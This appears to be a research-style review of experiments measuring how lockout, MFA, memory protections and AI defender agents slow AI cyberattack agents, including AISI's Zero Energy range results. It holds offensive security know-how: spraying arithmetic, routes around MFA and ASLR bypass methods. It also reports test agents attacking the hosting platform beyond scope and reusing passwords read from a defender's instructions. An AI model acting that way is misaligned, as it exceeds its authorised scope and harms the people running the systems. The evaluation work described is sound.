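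An older standard, OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, also sets a limit of 100 failed attempts on a single account, but the limit is per hour. At that rate an attacker could try a list of 10,000 common passwords in a little over four days. Under the NIST rule, the attacker would get through 1% of the list before the service disabled the password.

The NIST limit applies to consecutive failures, and the guideline recommends resetting the count when the real user logs in successfully. The limit therefore restricts guesses between successful logins, not over the life of the account. A practice target without simulated users never resets the count this way, so it makes lockout look slightly stronger than it is.

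Delays that grow with each failed login can slow an attacker much more than a fixed lockout. If the wait starts at one second and doubles every time, ten failures add up to about 17 minutes of waiting and twenty to about 12 days, which nearly rules out password guessing against a single account.

Per-account settings don't limit the total number of guesses in password spraying, however. Suppose a service locks an account after five failures, and each guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. An attacker who makes four guesses against one account, to stay below the threshold, has a 0.4% chance of getting in. If the attacker makes four guesses against each of 1,000 accounts, that is 4,000 guesses, and the chance that at least one is right is about 98%, assuming the guesses are independent. To stop this, the service has to count failures by source address or across the whole site, or prevent users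 from choosing common passwords, a control OWASP also lists.

If the target site has only one account, the designer of a lockout test more or less decides the result by choosing the password. A lockout of 15 minutes after five failures allows 40 guesses in a two-hour run. If the password is 30th on the agent's list, the agent succeeds with or without lockout, but if it is 500th, lockout appears to stop the attack completely. A fairer test uses many accounts, with passwords drawn at random from a realistic collection, and its report gives the number of accounts.

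The agent's instructions can also remove the effect of lockout. Happe and Cito ran an agent based on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o on a practice network that used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts. They told it not to guess passwords by brute force against the live network, because real attackers avoid a method that is easy to detect and locks accounts. It could still crack passwords offline by testing guesses on its own machine against scrambled passwords it had obtained, which lockout can't prevent. Both choices are realistic, but a test with the same instructions might find no difference between lockout on and off because the agent avoided most of the guessing that lockout restricts.

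Some evaluations use a scoring rule in place of lockout. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, the model had to find a valid password within a reasonable number of attempts, as a stand-in for real limits on guessing. This stops an agent from getting credit for a password it found after a million guesses. But a scoring rule applied afterwards doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed a locked account and changed its approach. Happe and Cito similarly argue that disabling lockout makes a simulation less realistic, because a tiny error in one guess can affect the rest of the attack.

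The software around the model, called the harness, probably matters a lot to how well lockout works. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) reports that models working alone make guesses that trigger lockouts, while dos Santos's harness keeps them within the network's policy. He was evaluating a tool he had built, and he did not compare the same attacks with lockout switched off. Still, a result for "GPT-6 Astra against lockout" would be hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

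Lockout can also harm the people it protects. If accounts lock after five wrong passwords, an outsider can lock 1,000 accounts with 5,000 guesses, and can do it again when the locks expire. According to CSF Tools, most automatic lockouts are temporary because of this denial-of-service risk. An AI attacker might cause the same disruption accidentally by guessing carelessly. A test should count the locked accounts in each run and report how many simulated users failed to log in, because locking out the whole staff does damage even if the attacker never gets in.

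### MFA and the routes it leaves open

MFA blocks any attack that relies on a password alone, so testing it is informative only if the target has at least one other way in.

Which routes remain depends on the type of factor and on how many accounts it covers:

| Route into the system | Typed codes on every account | Hardware keys on every account | Hardware keys on most accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
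| Stolen password alone | Closed | Closed | Open on the other accounts |
| Fake login page that relays the login | Open | Closed | Open on the other accounts |
| Stolen token from a browser that is already logged in | Open | Open | Open |
| Software flaw that needs no login | Open | Open | Open |

The second row covers the difference between ordinary and phishing-resistant MFA. NIST calls a login method phishing-resistant if it prevents an impostor site from obtaining a usable secret or code, without relying on the user to notice the fraud. A code the user types can't meet this definition, because nothing ties it to a particular login.

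Hardware keys and passkeys work only with the genuine site's address because their standard, WebAuthn, uses a separate secret for each site. The address that the browser has verified determines which secret is used. Some government smart cards instead sign details of the encrypted connection, so the signature is useless on any other connection.

Typed codes also depend on a limit on attempts. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker who already has the password and could guess once a second for a day would have about an 8% chance of success, even if the code kept changing. With the NIST limit of 100 attempts, the chance is 0.01%. Switching off lockout to measure its effect may therefore also weaken MFA, and only a design that tests the two controls in combination would reveal this.

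Partial MFA coverage is a bigger weakness than it looks. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, 99% of them with MFA, and an attacker has the passwords of 50 accounts chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 50 lacks MFA is about 40%. With 90% coverage, the chance is over 99%. If any account is good enough for the attacker's purpose, the result depends largely on the few accounts without MFA. So describing a test arm as "MFA on" is not enough. The tester should report which factor is used, the share of accounts with it, any weaker fallback for users who lose their device, and how long a login lasts.

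In a fair test, the agent should have a working password from the start in both arms, because otherwise many runs will fail before they reach the MFA prompt. With the password supplied, the undefended arm mostly confirms that the agent can log in, and the defended arm measures how often it finds a route that MFA leaves open. It makes sense to build a separate target for each route, because an average over several routes would mainly reflect how many of each kind the designer included.

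Fake login pages are particularly hard to test because they need a victim. Unless volunteers play the victim, the result largely depends on how the designer assumes a user would behave. Every convincing page would succeed if the simulated user always typed in the code, and MFA would appear to stop them all if the user never did.

### Account takeovers before AI agents

Researchers at Google and New York University examined more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018 (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*). When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for a further proof of identity, called a challenge. Standard MFA uses many of the same proofs, but users switch it on and expect it. The table shows the share of challenges that attackers failed to pass, including those they skipped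 or abandoned.

| Challenge | Automated bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | Too few cases |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Naming the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |

Questions about personal information did worst. A question about where the user had last logged in stopped only 10% of phishing attempts, presumably because victims had typed the answer into the fake page. Security keys stopped every attack, but there were so few cases that the margins of error were 25 percentage points for bots and 28 for phishing. The targeted attacks included only two attempts on accounts with keys.

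Doerfler and colleagues think phone prompts beat text messages partly because the prompt shows the location and device of the person trying to log in. A victim in London who sees a login from another country has a reason to refuse. A text message contains only a code, which may also remain valid for much longer than the prompt.

These percentages don't come from an on/off experiment. Google's system, not the researchers, chose the challenge for each attempt. It picked the strongest one that the account's owner should be able to pass, so the people who got phone prompts differed from those who got questions. The attackers were the ones that Google's threat intelligence could identify, not a random sample. Every attempt in the table met a challenge, so the study has no undefended arm. In the phishing cases, it's reasonable to assume that an attacker with the correct password would have got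 in without a challenge. That is less clear for bots, some of which may only have been checking whether passwords worked.

The perfect scores against bots are therefore weak evidence about AI attackers. They show that the simple bots of 2018 couldn't supply a code or didn't try. An AI agent that can build a fake login page and write to a victim is more like the phishers and targeted attackers in the other columns.

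Those columns give rates per challenge, and attackers can try again. The targeted attacks that succeeded involved between one and nine challenges. If an attacker has a 24% chance of passing each text-message challenge, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least one of three is about 56%.

The study also measured how often legitimate users passed login challenges. In one experiment, Google challenged users logging in from a familiar device or network. Only 35% completed a phone prompt and 45% entered a texted code, although they could skip the challenge after five seconds, which must have lowered both figures. Among users who had chosen two-factor login, the rates were 76% and 82%. Over 97% of users eventually got into their accounts. Google (2019) said on its security blog that it doesn't challenge every login because of the inconvenience to users and the risk of locking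 them out. It added that 38% of users in an experiment did not have their phone to hand.

A Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to comparing MFA on and off. It started from business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample by hand, and the researchers used the results to estimate the number of compromises among all accounts. The estimated compromise rate was 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without it, a reduction of 99.22%.

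Reviewers confirmed that attackers had tried leaked passwords on 7,861 accounts with MFA. MFA failed in 1.44% of these cases. The failure rate was 1.66% for text messages and just under 1% for Microsoft's authenticator app.

The 99.22% figure compares different accounts, and nobody assigned MFA to them at random. Each organisation's administrators decide whether to require it, and those who do may also require better passwords and watch their systems more closely. These other precautions could account for some of the difference, but the accounts without MFA were about 127 times as likely to be compromised. Even if other weaknesses made them ten times as vulnerable, MFA itself would still have cut the risk by about 92%.

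The figure may not hold for a different mix of attackers. Suppose 99% of attacks on accounts with text-message codes come from bots and 1% are targeted. At Google's 2018 rates, the codes would stop 99.8% of attacks. If half of the attacks were targeted, the codes would stop 88%. Targeted attacks used to be rare partly because they took up a skilled person's time. If AI agents can run them in bulk, typed codes could stop a much smaller share of attacks, even if they work as well as before against each type.

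## What have on/off tests of other defences shown?

The published experiments closest to the ideal on/off test study defences other than perimeter controls. One switches memory protections on and off. These act inside a machine once the attacker's input has reached a vulnerable program. Another adds AI defender agents to a network. The results can't replace the missing measurements of WAFs, account lockout, rate limits or MFA, but they show how much a defence's effect can depend on the attacking model and on which undefended runs the researchers compare it with.

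### Memory protections in ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary "userspace" programs, such as video and encryption software; 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers; and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Within two hours, it must turn that input into an attack that runs code on the target and reads a flag.

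The researchers could switch several standard protections on or off. Address randomisation (ASLR) loads a program at a different place in memory each time, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. The kernel has its own version of this. A stack canary is a secret value placed where an overflow would overwrite it, and the program stops if the value changes. V8's heap sandbox keeps a corrupted object from pointing to arbitrary memory. On the kernel tasks, the researchers could also deny ordinary programs "user namespaces", a feature that exposes more kernel code to attack.

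With the protections off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. The researchers then reran each model on the tasks it had solved, with the protections on. The table gives each model's successes before and after.

| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel | All | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
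| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 | 0% |

The four other models are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1.

The protections hurt weaker models more. With protections off, Mythos Preview solved about three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4, but with protections on it solved 15 times as many. Some of that increase could be luck, if the weaker models' original successes were harder to repeat. The effect also depends on the type of software. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 successes and GPT-5.5 kept 11%, but on userspace programs they kept 23% and 14%. The kernel numbers are too small to compare the two models.

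### How much of the drop is real?

Even without the protections, the models would have failed some of the solved tasks on a second attempt. Wang and colleagues did not rerun those tasks with the protections off, so we don't know how many. If Mythos Preview could repeat 80% of its successes, a second undefended run would have produced about 126 successes, and the protections would have cut success by 64% instead of the apparent 71%. If it could repeat only 60%, the cut would be 52%. The protections would have had no effect only if Mythos Preview could repeat just 29% of its successes and GPT-5.4 just 6%, which is hard to believe. The protections therefore almost certainly work, but their effect is smaller than the table shows.

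The 741 tasks that Mythos Preview failed with the protections off were never run with them on. This also exaggerates the drop, because solving even 1% of those tasks by luck would have raised its total with the protections on from 45 to about 52.

The scoring probably adds to the exaggeration. A run counts as a success only if the agent exploits the flaw named in the task, which an AI judge checks by reading the record of the run. In the undefended test, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them through some other flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 90 through another flaw. Some agents had decided that the named flaw was unexploitable and looked for new ones. The rule makes sense for judging how severe a particular flaw is, but an attacker can use any flaw that works. If ASLR stops the agent from exploiting the named flaw and it breaks in through another, the run is scored as a failure,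 which makes ASLR look more effective than it was.

It is also unclear how many tasks can be solved with the protections on. Working attacks exist for some of the kernel tasks, but not for the whole benchmark. Denying user namespaces can put a kernel flaw out of reach, while ASLR often just makes the attack take longer. When the researchers allowed six hours with the protections off, Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well past two hours, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. If the reruns with protections on had the same two-hour limit as the main test, some of Mythos Preview's failures may have been unfinished attacks.

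### Separate switches, one combined result

The published results compare all the protections off with all of them on, even though each has its own switch, so they can't show whether ASLR or the sandbox did more to protect V8.

One V8 attack by GPT-5.4 suggests that the protections overlap. The attack worked with the protections off. With them on, ASLR stopped the agent from working out the addresses it needed and sandboxing blocked later steps, so either protection alone might have been enough to stop the attack.

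Some agents defeated ASLR by overwriting only part of an address, leaving the randomised part intact, or by guessing the few bits they didn't know. Agents that escaped the V8 sandbox used techniques that security researchers had already published. Guessing can take many tries, and the test made this easy by letting an agent request a fresh copy of the target at any time. On a real server, repeated crashes would appear in the logs, and a rate limit might slow the guessing. The benchmark doesn't measure stealth, so its results don't show how often an alert defender would have noticed the attacks.

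Wang and colleagues give costs only for the undefended runs. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $259 per success once failures are included. If a defended pass over all 898 tasks had cost the same and produced only the 21 known successes, each success would have cost roughly $1,480. The size of this increase is a guess, since the defended runs may well have been longer.

The paper contains a second on/off test, of OpenAI's default misuse filters. The main experiments ran with the AI companies' misuse filters switched off. When the researchers switched OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked the agent before its first action in 88.2% of runs. In the remaining runs, the agent got no further than looking around. The agent used the ordinary prompt, which did not disguise the task. An attacker who rewords the request or switches to another model could do better.

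The paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The academic authors designed the benchmark, and the companies gave feedback and access, and helped run some experiments. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and only Anthropic's software judged its successes, while two companies' judges scored most other models. These differences affect comparisons between models more than the before-and-after comparison for one model.

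### AI defenders on two small networks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 against the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders used either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that organisations can run on their own machines. In the 60-minute sessions on two practice networks, the researchers tried a single defender on one important machine, a defender on every machine, and a single defender with full control of the network.

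| Defender placement | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One machine only | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender per machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper reports a fall from 100% to 0% for both networks, but this is true only of the smaller one. The paper's results table shows a fall from 67% for the larger one.

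Each condition seems to have been tested in only one session, and every comparison on a network used the same undefended session as its baseline. The results are therefore noisy. On the larger network, for example, the attacker took 21 flags with a defender on one employee's machine and 20 with no defender. But chance probably doesn't explain the results when every machine was defended. The attacker took no flags in any of those eight sessions, and at least 60% of the flags in each of the other ten.

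The way the defenders got those zeros is a bigger problem. On the 30-machine network, they set the firewalls to drop incoming traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. Their instructions were to keep services running, but the paper reports no test of whether a legitimate user could still connect. The paper presents alias2-mini's match with the larger model here as notable, but cutting off a server takes little skill.

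The results from defending a single machine are more useful. On the small network, the defender secured one of two web servers in 5 to 14 minutes, but the attacker used the same flaw on the other server and took four flags from the databases behind it. On the larger network, the defender secured one of ten web servers and the other nine remained open. For two of the three machines the researchers chose, defending the machine made no real difference to the attacker's total. A WAF in front of one of ten identical servers would presumably make as little difference.

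### Two larger ranges and their baselines

The researchers also used two professional cyber ranges, one modelled on a company and one on a hospital and a government agency. They call the second a military scenario. Here the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker, with a map of the network and administrator passwords. The paper reports these sessions:

| Range | Defender | Length | Machines taken over |
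|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 5 h 4 min | 6 |
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Military | None | 4 h 10 min | 3 |
| Military | None | 11 h 24 min | 8 |
| Military | None | 10 h 5 min | 3 |
| Military | None | 22 h 18 min | 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

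The 45% reduction and threefold slowdown on the enterprise range compare the Opus 4.6 defender with the undefended session in which the attacker did better, out of two. In the other, the attacker took six machines, the same number as it took against the defender. Workstations crashed during that session, so it may understate what the attacker could do. Still, the two undefended sessions differ by five machines, which is as large as the defender's measured effect, so they are an unreliable baseline. The researchers also tried different versions of the attacker in the undefended sessions and then picked one for the defended sessions, so the attacker may have differed between the two conditions.

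A plausible cause of the slowdown is that the Opus 4.6 defender changed every password on the company's domain, which forced the attacker to find new ones. But the defender left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, which had logged the commands that set the new domain passwords. The attacker read one of the new passwords in the logs and took over the domain. On/off tests of perimeter controls could miss a similar side effect if, say, the agent couldn't reach the WAF's own management page.

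Alias2-mini noticed the attacker on this range in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but defended the range far less well. It changed no domain passwords, left the monitoring system's defaults unchanged, and locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour. Early detection helped very little without a useful response, and the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines it had discovered, as many as in the better undefended session.

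### The hardening that was already there

On the military range, the attacker compromised no machines against either defender. The fairest available comparison is with the undefended session closest in length to alias2-mini's, in which the attacker compromised three machines, all of them firewalls. This comparison has only one session on each side. The attacker compromised 16 machines in another undefended session, but that session lasted 22 hours and followed three others that may have supplied information for it, so using it as the baseline would exaggerate the effect of both defenders. The paper treats the undefended sessions as one effort of about 48 hours.

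Even that difference may not be due to the defender. Alias2-mini put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of the firewalls, watched the internal network while the attack came from outside, and never detected the attacker. It did almost nothing to stop the attack, yet the attacker made no progress. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the range's existing hardening: strong passwords, delays on the mail server, blocked file paths on the web server, and fail2ban, a program that temporarily blocks addresses after repeated failed logins.

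Fail2ban is the closest thing to a perimeter control in these experiments, since it works rather like a lockout that counts failed attempts by source address. Nobody switched it off, so its share of the effect is unknown. The same hardening was presumably in place during the undefended sessions, when the attacker cracked a shared administrator password and used it to get into six more machines. If so, the hardening delayed the attacker for many hours but didn't stop it.

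On this range, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked its address 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block by faking its address and by going through a remote-access service that the defender had overlooked. It reached login prompts through that service but had no valid password. The address block alone would therefore have left a way in, and the passwords seem to have kept the attacker out.

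Two observations matter for running any test arm with defences on. When defenders blocked the attacker from its targets, it sometimes attacked the platform that hosted the range, until the researchers prohibited this in its prompt. In one session, the attacker read the defender's instructions on a shared computer and used the administrator passwords in them. The researchers then put the two agents on separate machines. They also told the attacker to work slowly and stealthily, but its scanning and password guessing set off thousands of alerts. Asking a model for stealth evidently doesn't guarantee it, although the researchers didn't compare this prompt with one that left the request out.

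### Who benefits from the results

The paper declares no competing interests, but most of its authors work for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that makes alias2-mini, and others work for the company that supplied the two larger ranges. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the findings to promote alias2-mini to defence ministries and infrastructure investors. It says that the model matched a leading cloud model's results and finished its initial hardening in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15. It describes the Opus 4.6 defender's mistake with the monitoring passwords but leaves out alias2-mini's 11 lost machines and its self-lockout. The paper itself reports both in detail, so the commercial interest shows more in the marketing than in the data, though it is still a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

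### Twenty more runs on the same ranges

A follow-up, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), used the same two ranges and had an Opus 4.6 attacker imitate each of five state-linked hacking groups. Each imitation faced both defender models on both ranges, for a total of 20 experiments, each run once. The defender again had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

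The researchers classed all ten runs on the enterprise range as compromises and all ten on the military range as defended or stalemates, regardless of which group the attacker imitated or which model defended. They concluded that the network's layout decided the outcome.

This conclusion goes further than the data support. Every run had a defender, so the experiment can't show what the defenders contributed on either range. On the military range, an undefended attacker might also have achieved little in five and a half hours, judging by the earlier session that yielded three firewalls in just over four. With only two ranges, the experiment also can't separate the effect of the network layout from the effects of other differences between them. The military range had isolated network segments but also strong passwords, and in one run the attacker made more than 50,000 guesses there without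 finding a valid login. The enterprise range had a flatter layout and factory passwords on its security tools. In eight of ten runs, the attacker used those passwords to take over the software that managed the company's machines.

The win-or-lose scoring also hides a clear difference between the defenders. On the enterprise range, the attacker took an average of 4.6 machines from the Opus 4.6 defender and 9.8 from alias2-mini:

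| Group imitated | Machines lost, Opus 4.6 defender | Machines lost, alias2-mini defender |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 |

Alias2-mini lost more machines in all five pairs. If the two models were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence is therefore suggestive on its own, and stronger when combined with the earlier enterprise runs.

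The criteria for a win or a loss were not entirely consistent either. An enterprise run in which the attacker took two firewalls and got no further counts as a compromise, but a military run in which it took two machines counts as defended because the defender's session had already ended. Counting the machines taken in both cases would have avoided the problem.

Balassone and colleagues say the most effective defensive step was changing the factory passwords before the attack. The runs are consistent with that, but the defenders chose whether to change the passwords, and those that did may also have defended better in other ways. A simple on/off test could settle this. It would run the enterprise range with factory passwords and with strong ones, each with and without an AI defender, with several runs of equal length for each of the four combinations. If strong passwords alone brought the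 losses close to zero, the layout would matter less than the researchers think.

### What carries over to perimeter controls

The design of ExploitGym would transfer fairly directly to perimeter defences. It has identical targets, a switch for each protection, fresh flags and automatic scoring. A set of vulnerable web applications could be set up the same way, with a WAF or rate limit as the protection switched on and off. However, it would be better to divide the runs more evenly between conditions. In ExploitGym, seven models each attempted 898 tasks with the protections off, for a total of 6,286 runs, but made only 369 runs with them on. A test of four perimeter controls on 100 web targets would need 500 runs per model, with each target attempted once under each control alone and once with no controls. This would include targets that the agent failed to exploit even without defences, and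 it would measure the effect of each control separately.

Partial effects probably carry over to perimeter defences too, at least for controls that add friction. The memory protections in ExploitGym took decades to develop, and the best model still beat them on 45 tasks. The same protections cut four other models' successes to zero. A stronger model might also solve some of PACEbench's WAF tasks, on which the tested models scored zero.

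The effect sizes do not carry over to WAFs. ExploitGym's agents had the target's source code and a working trigger for the flaw, so they could study the program closely before attacking. An outsider facing a commercial WAF usually can't see its rules and has to learn from blocked requests, which might make the WAF harder to beat than ASLR. But a WAF misses attacks that look like ordinary requests. Memory protections also tend to be either on or off, with few settings that annoy legitimate users, whereas a WAF's effect depends heavily on how strict it is.

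The AI defenders are even less like a perimeter control. They had administrator access, changed passwords across a network and adapted to what the attacker did, whereas a lockout rule is fixed. We therefore cannot use the 45% reduction in machines lost on the enterprise range to estimate the effect of lockout, or the 71% drop in ExploitGym to estimate the effect of a WAF.

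## Do results hold on hardened networks and against stronger models?

A network that keeps out one AI model may not keep out another released a few months later. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, from September and November, succeeded in every run that finished. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol could have concluded that the network's defences would keep AI attackers out.

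### The Zero Energy range

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, without deliberately including a route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports secondhand that this review found no complete route.

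The network has three Active Directory forests (separate groups of accounts and machines, each with its own administrators), one each for corporate systems, management and research. According to Help Net Security, one login covers several services, administrators do sensitive work on a dedicated machine, and the systems sign or encrypt the traffic between them. The network also has endpoint protection, software on each machine that looks for malicious files and behaviour. This list of protections is incomplete, but it includes no WAF, lockout, rate limit or MFA.

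The agents began on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login credentials. They had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research domain's built-in administrator account. Unlike in AISI's July test, they had no internet access.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
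| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Both models had perfect scores, but with so few runs, their true success rates could be as low as about 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The result surprised AISI, which had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It regards the results as a minimum, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve them.

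### What was missing from the defences

The test's most important flaw for perimeter defences was a router configuration error. AISI had meant the agents to break into the outer machines first, but the error let them fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach internal services and domain controllers (the servers that check logins) straight from the Kali machine. Mathur quotes AISI as describing this position as "assumed compromise". The boundary between outside and inside was in effect off in every run, so the results can't show whether the models would have got through it.

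In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the network isolation and start some agents outside the network and others inside. If both sets of runs use the same models and budgets, the difference in their results will measure how much the boundary hinders the attacker. Comparing the new outside runs with the December results would not measure this, because the isolation will have changed too.

AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections that worked badly on its virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in a part of memory that other software on the machine can't normally read. Attackers often use stolen secrets to move between Windows machines, so turning it off may have made the attack easier, although Credential Guard would not have protected the password hashes stored on the domain controllers. The machines had no software patches from September or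 later, so they lacked at least ten weeks of fixes when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November.

The endpoint protection ran automatically, but no human or AI team responded to what it found. This matters a lot in an attack that lasts 15 or 43 hours. If an alert had come in the first hour and a team had taken another hour to react, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would still have had more than 13 hours left.

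Other features of the range may have made it harder than a real target. It was small, with no real users and none of the old, neglected systems that give attackers openings in most companies. It also had no cloud services, and it's unclear whether adding them would help the attacker or the defender.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a companion post by Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer. Haigh warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. Neither judgement depends on how much any one control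 helped.

### Why The Last Ones is not a baseline

AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, is not a suitable undefended arm for this experiment. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Treating The Last Ones as the undefended arm and Zero Energy as the defended one would imply that switching the defences on raised the best success rate from 30% to 100%.

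That absurd result comes from comparing two tests that differ in nearly everything:

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Three forests with stronger controls |
| Route to the goal | Planted, 32 steps | None planted |
| Goal | Take over the whole network | Obtain one administrator's password hash |
| Models in these results | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |

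The two ranges are also easy to confuse. Mathur's article calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", which is AISI's description of The Last Ones.

An ablation would need a copy of Zero Energy with the same forests, accounts and goal but without the extra controls. Twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs on it would cost roughly $2,000 at the median price. Because the model already succeeds every time with the controls on, these runs could show an effect only on time, cost or alerts.

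Testing GPT-5.6 Sol on the twin would probably be more informative. If it solved the twin in eight runs out of ten, Zero Energy's controls would have stopped a model that otherwise usually gets in. If it failed on the twin too, its failures on Zero Energy would not be evidence that hardening works.

### What counts as hardened?

Irregular's September assessment of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict AISI's result. Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

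Its main test suite, FrontierCyber, sets agents against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The success rates by predicted difficulty were:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened", though it may mean the Elite challenges. Below Elite, the difficulty labels don't predict the models' results very well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular doesn't give the number of Elite challenges, so it is unclear how much can be concluded from the two zeros.

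Some targets had protections removed. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which would normally have contained the attack. Irregular could have tested the sandbox's effect by repeating the challenge with it on.

AISI uses "hardened" for a whole network with strong security settings. Zero Energy meets that definition even though its patches are old, it lacks some Windows protections and it has nobody monitoring it. Irregular seems to have meant individual products. An agent on a network can combine small weaknesses from many machines, as AISI reports the Astra models did, but a single well-built product may have none to combine. GPT-6 Astra could therefore succeed against one kind of hardened target and fail against the other.

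OpenAI also uses "hardened" in its definition of Critical cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Diario TI reports that OpenAI places both Astra models at this level. If the three organisations meant the same thing by "hardened", GPT-6 Astra both could and couldn't attack hardened targets. A test report would be clearer if it listed the controls that were on, the date of the last patch and who was responding to alerts.

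### Evasion and detection

GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in almost everything Irregular measured except evasion. Its average success rate on long, multi-stage operations was 59%, up from 27%. In a separate suite of 22 short challenges, it scored 100% on both network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% respectively. On evasion it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

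The evasion score barely moved, although it had plenty of room to rise, unlike the other scores in this suite. This is weak evidence that evasion has stopped improving. The 22 challenges cover three areas, so the evasion group is small, and a real gain of several points could easily go unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once, and the two it never solved were both evasion tasks.

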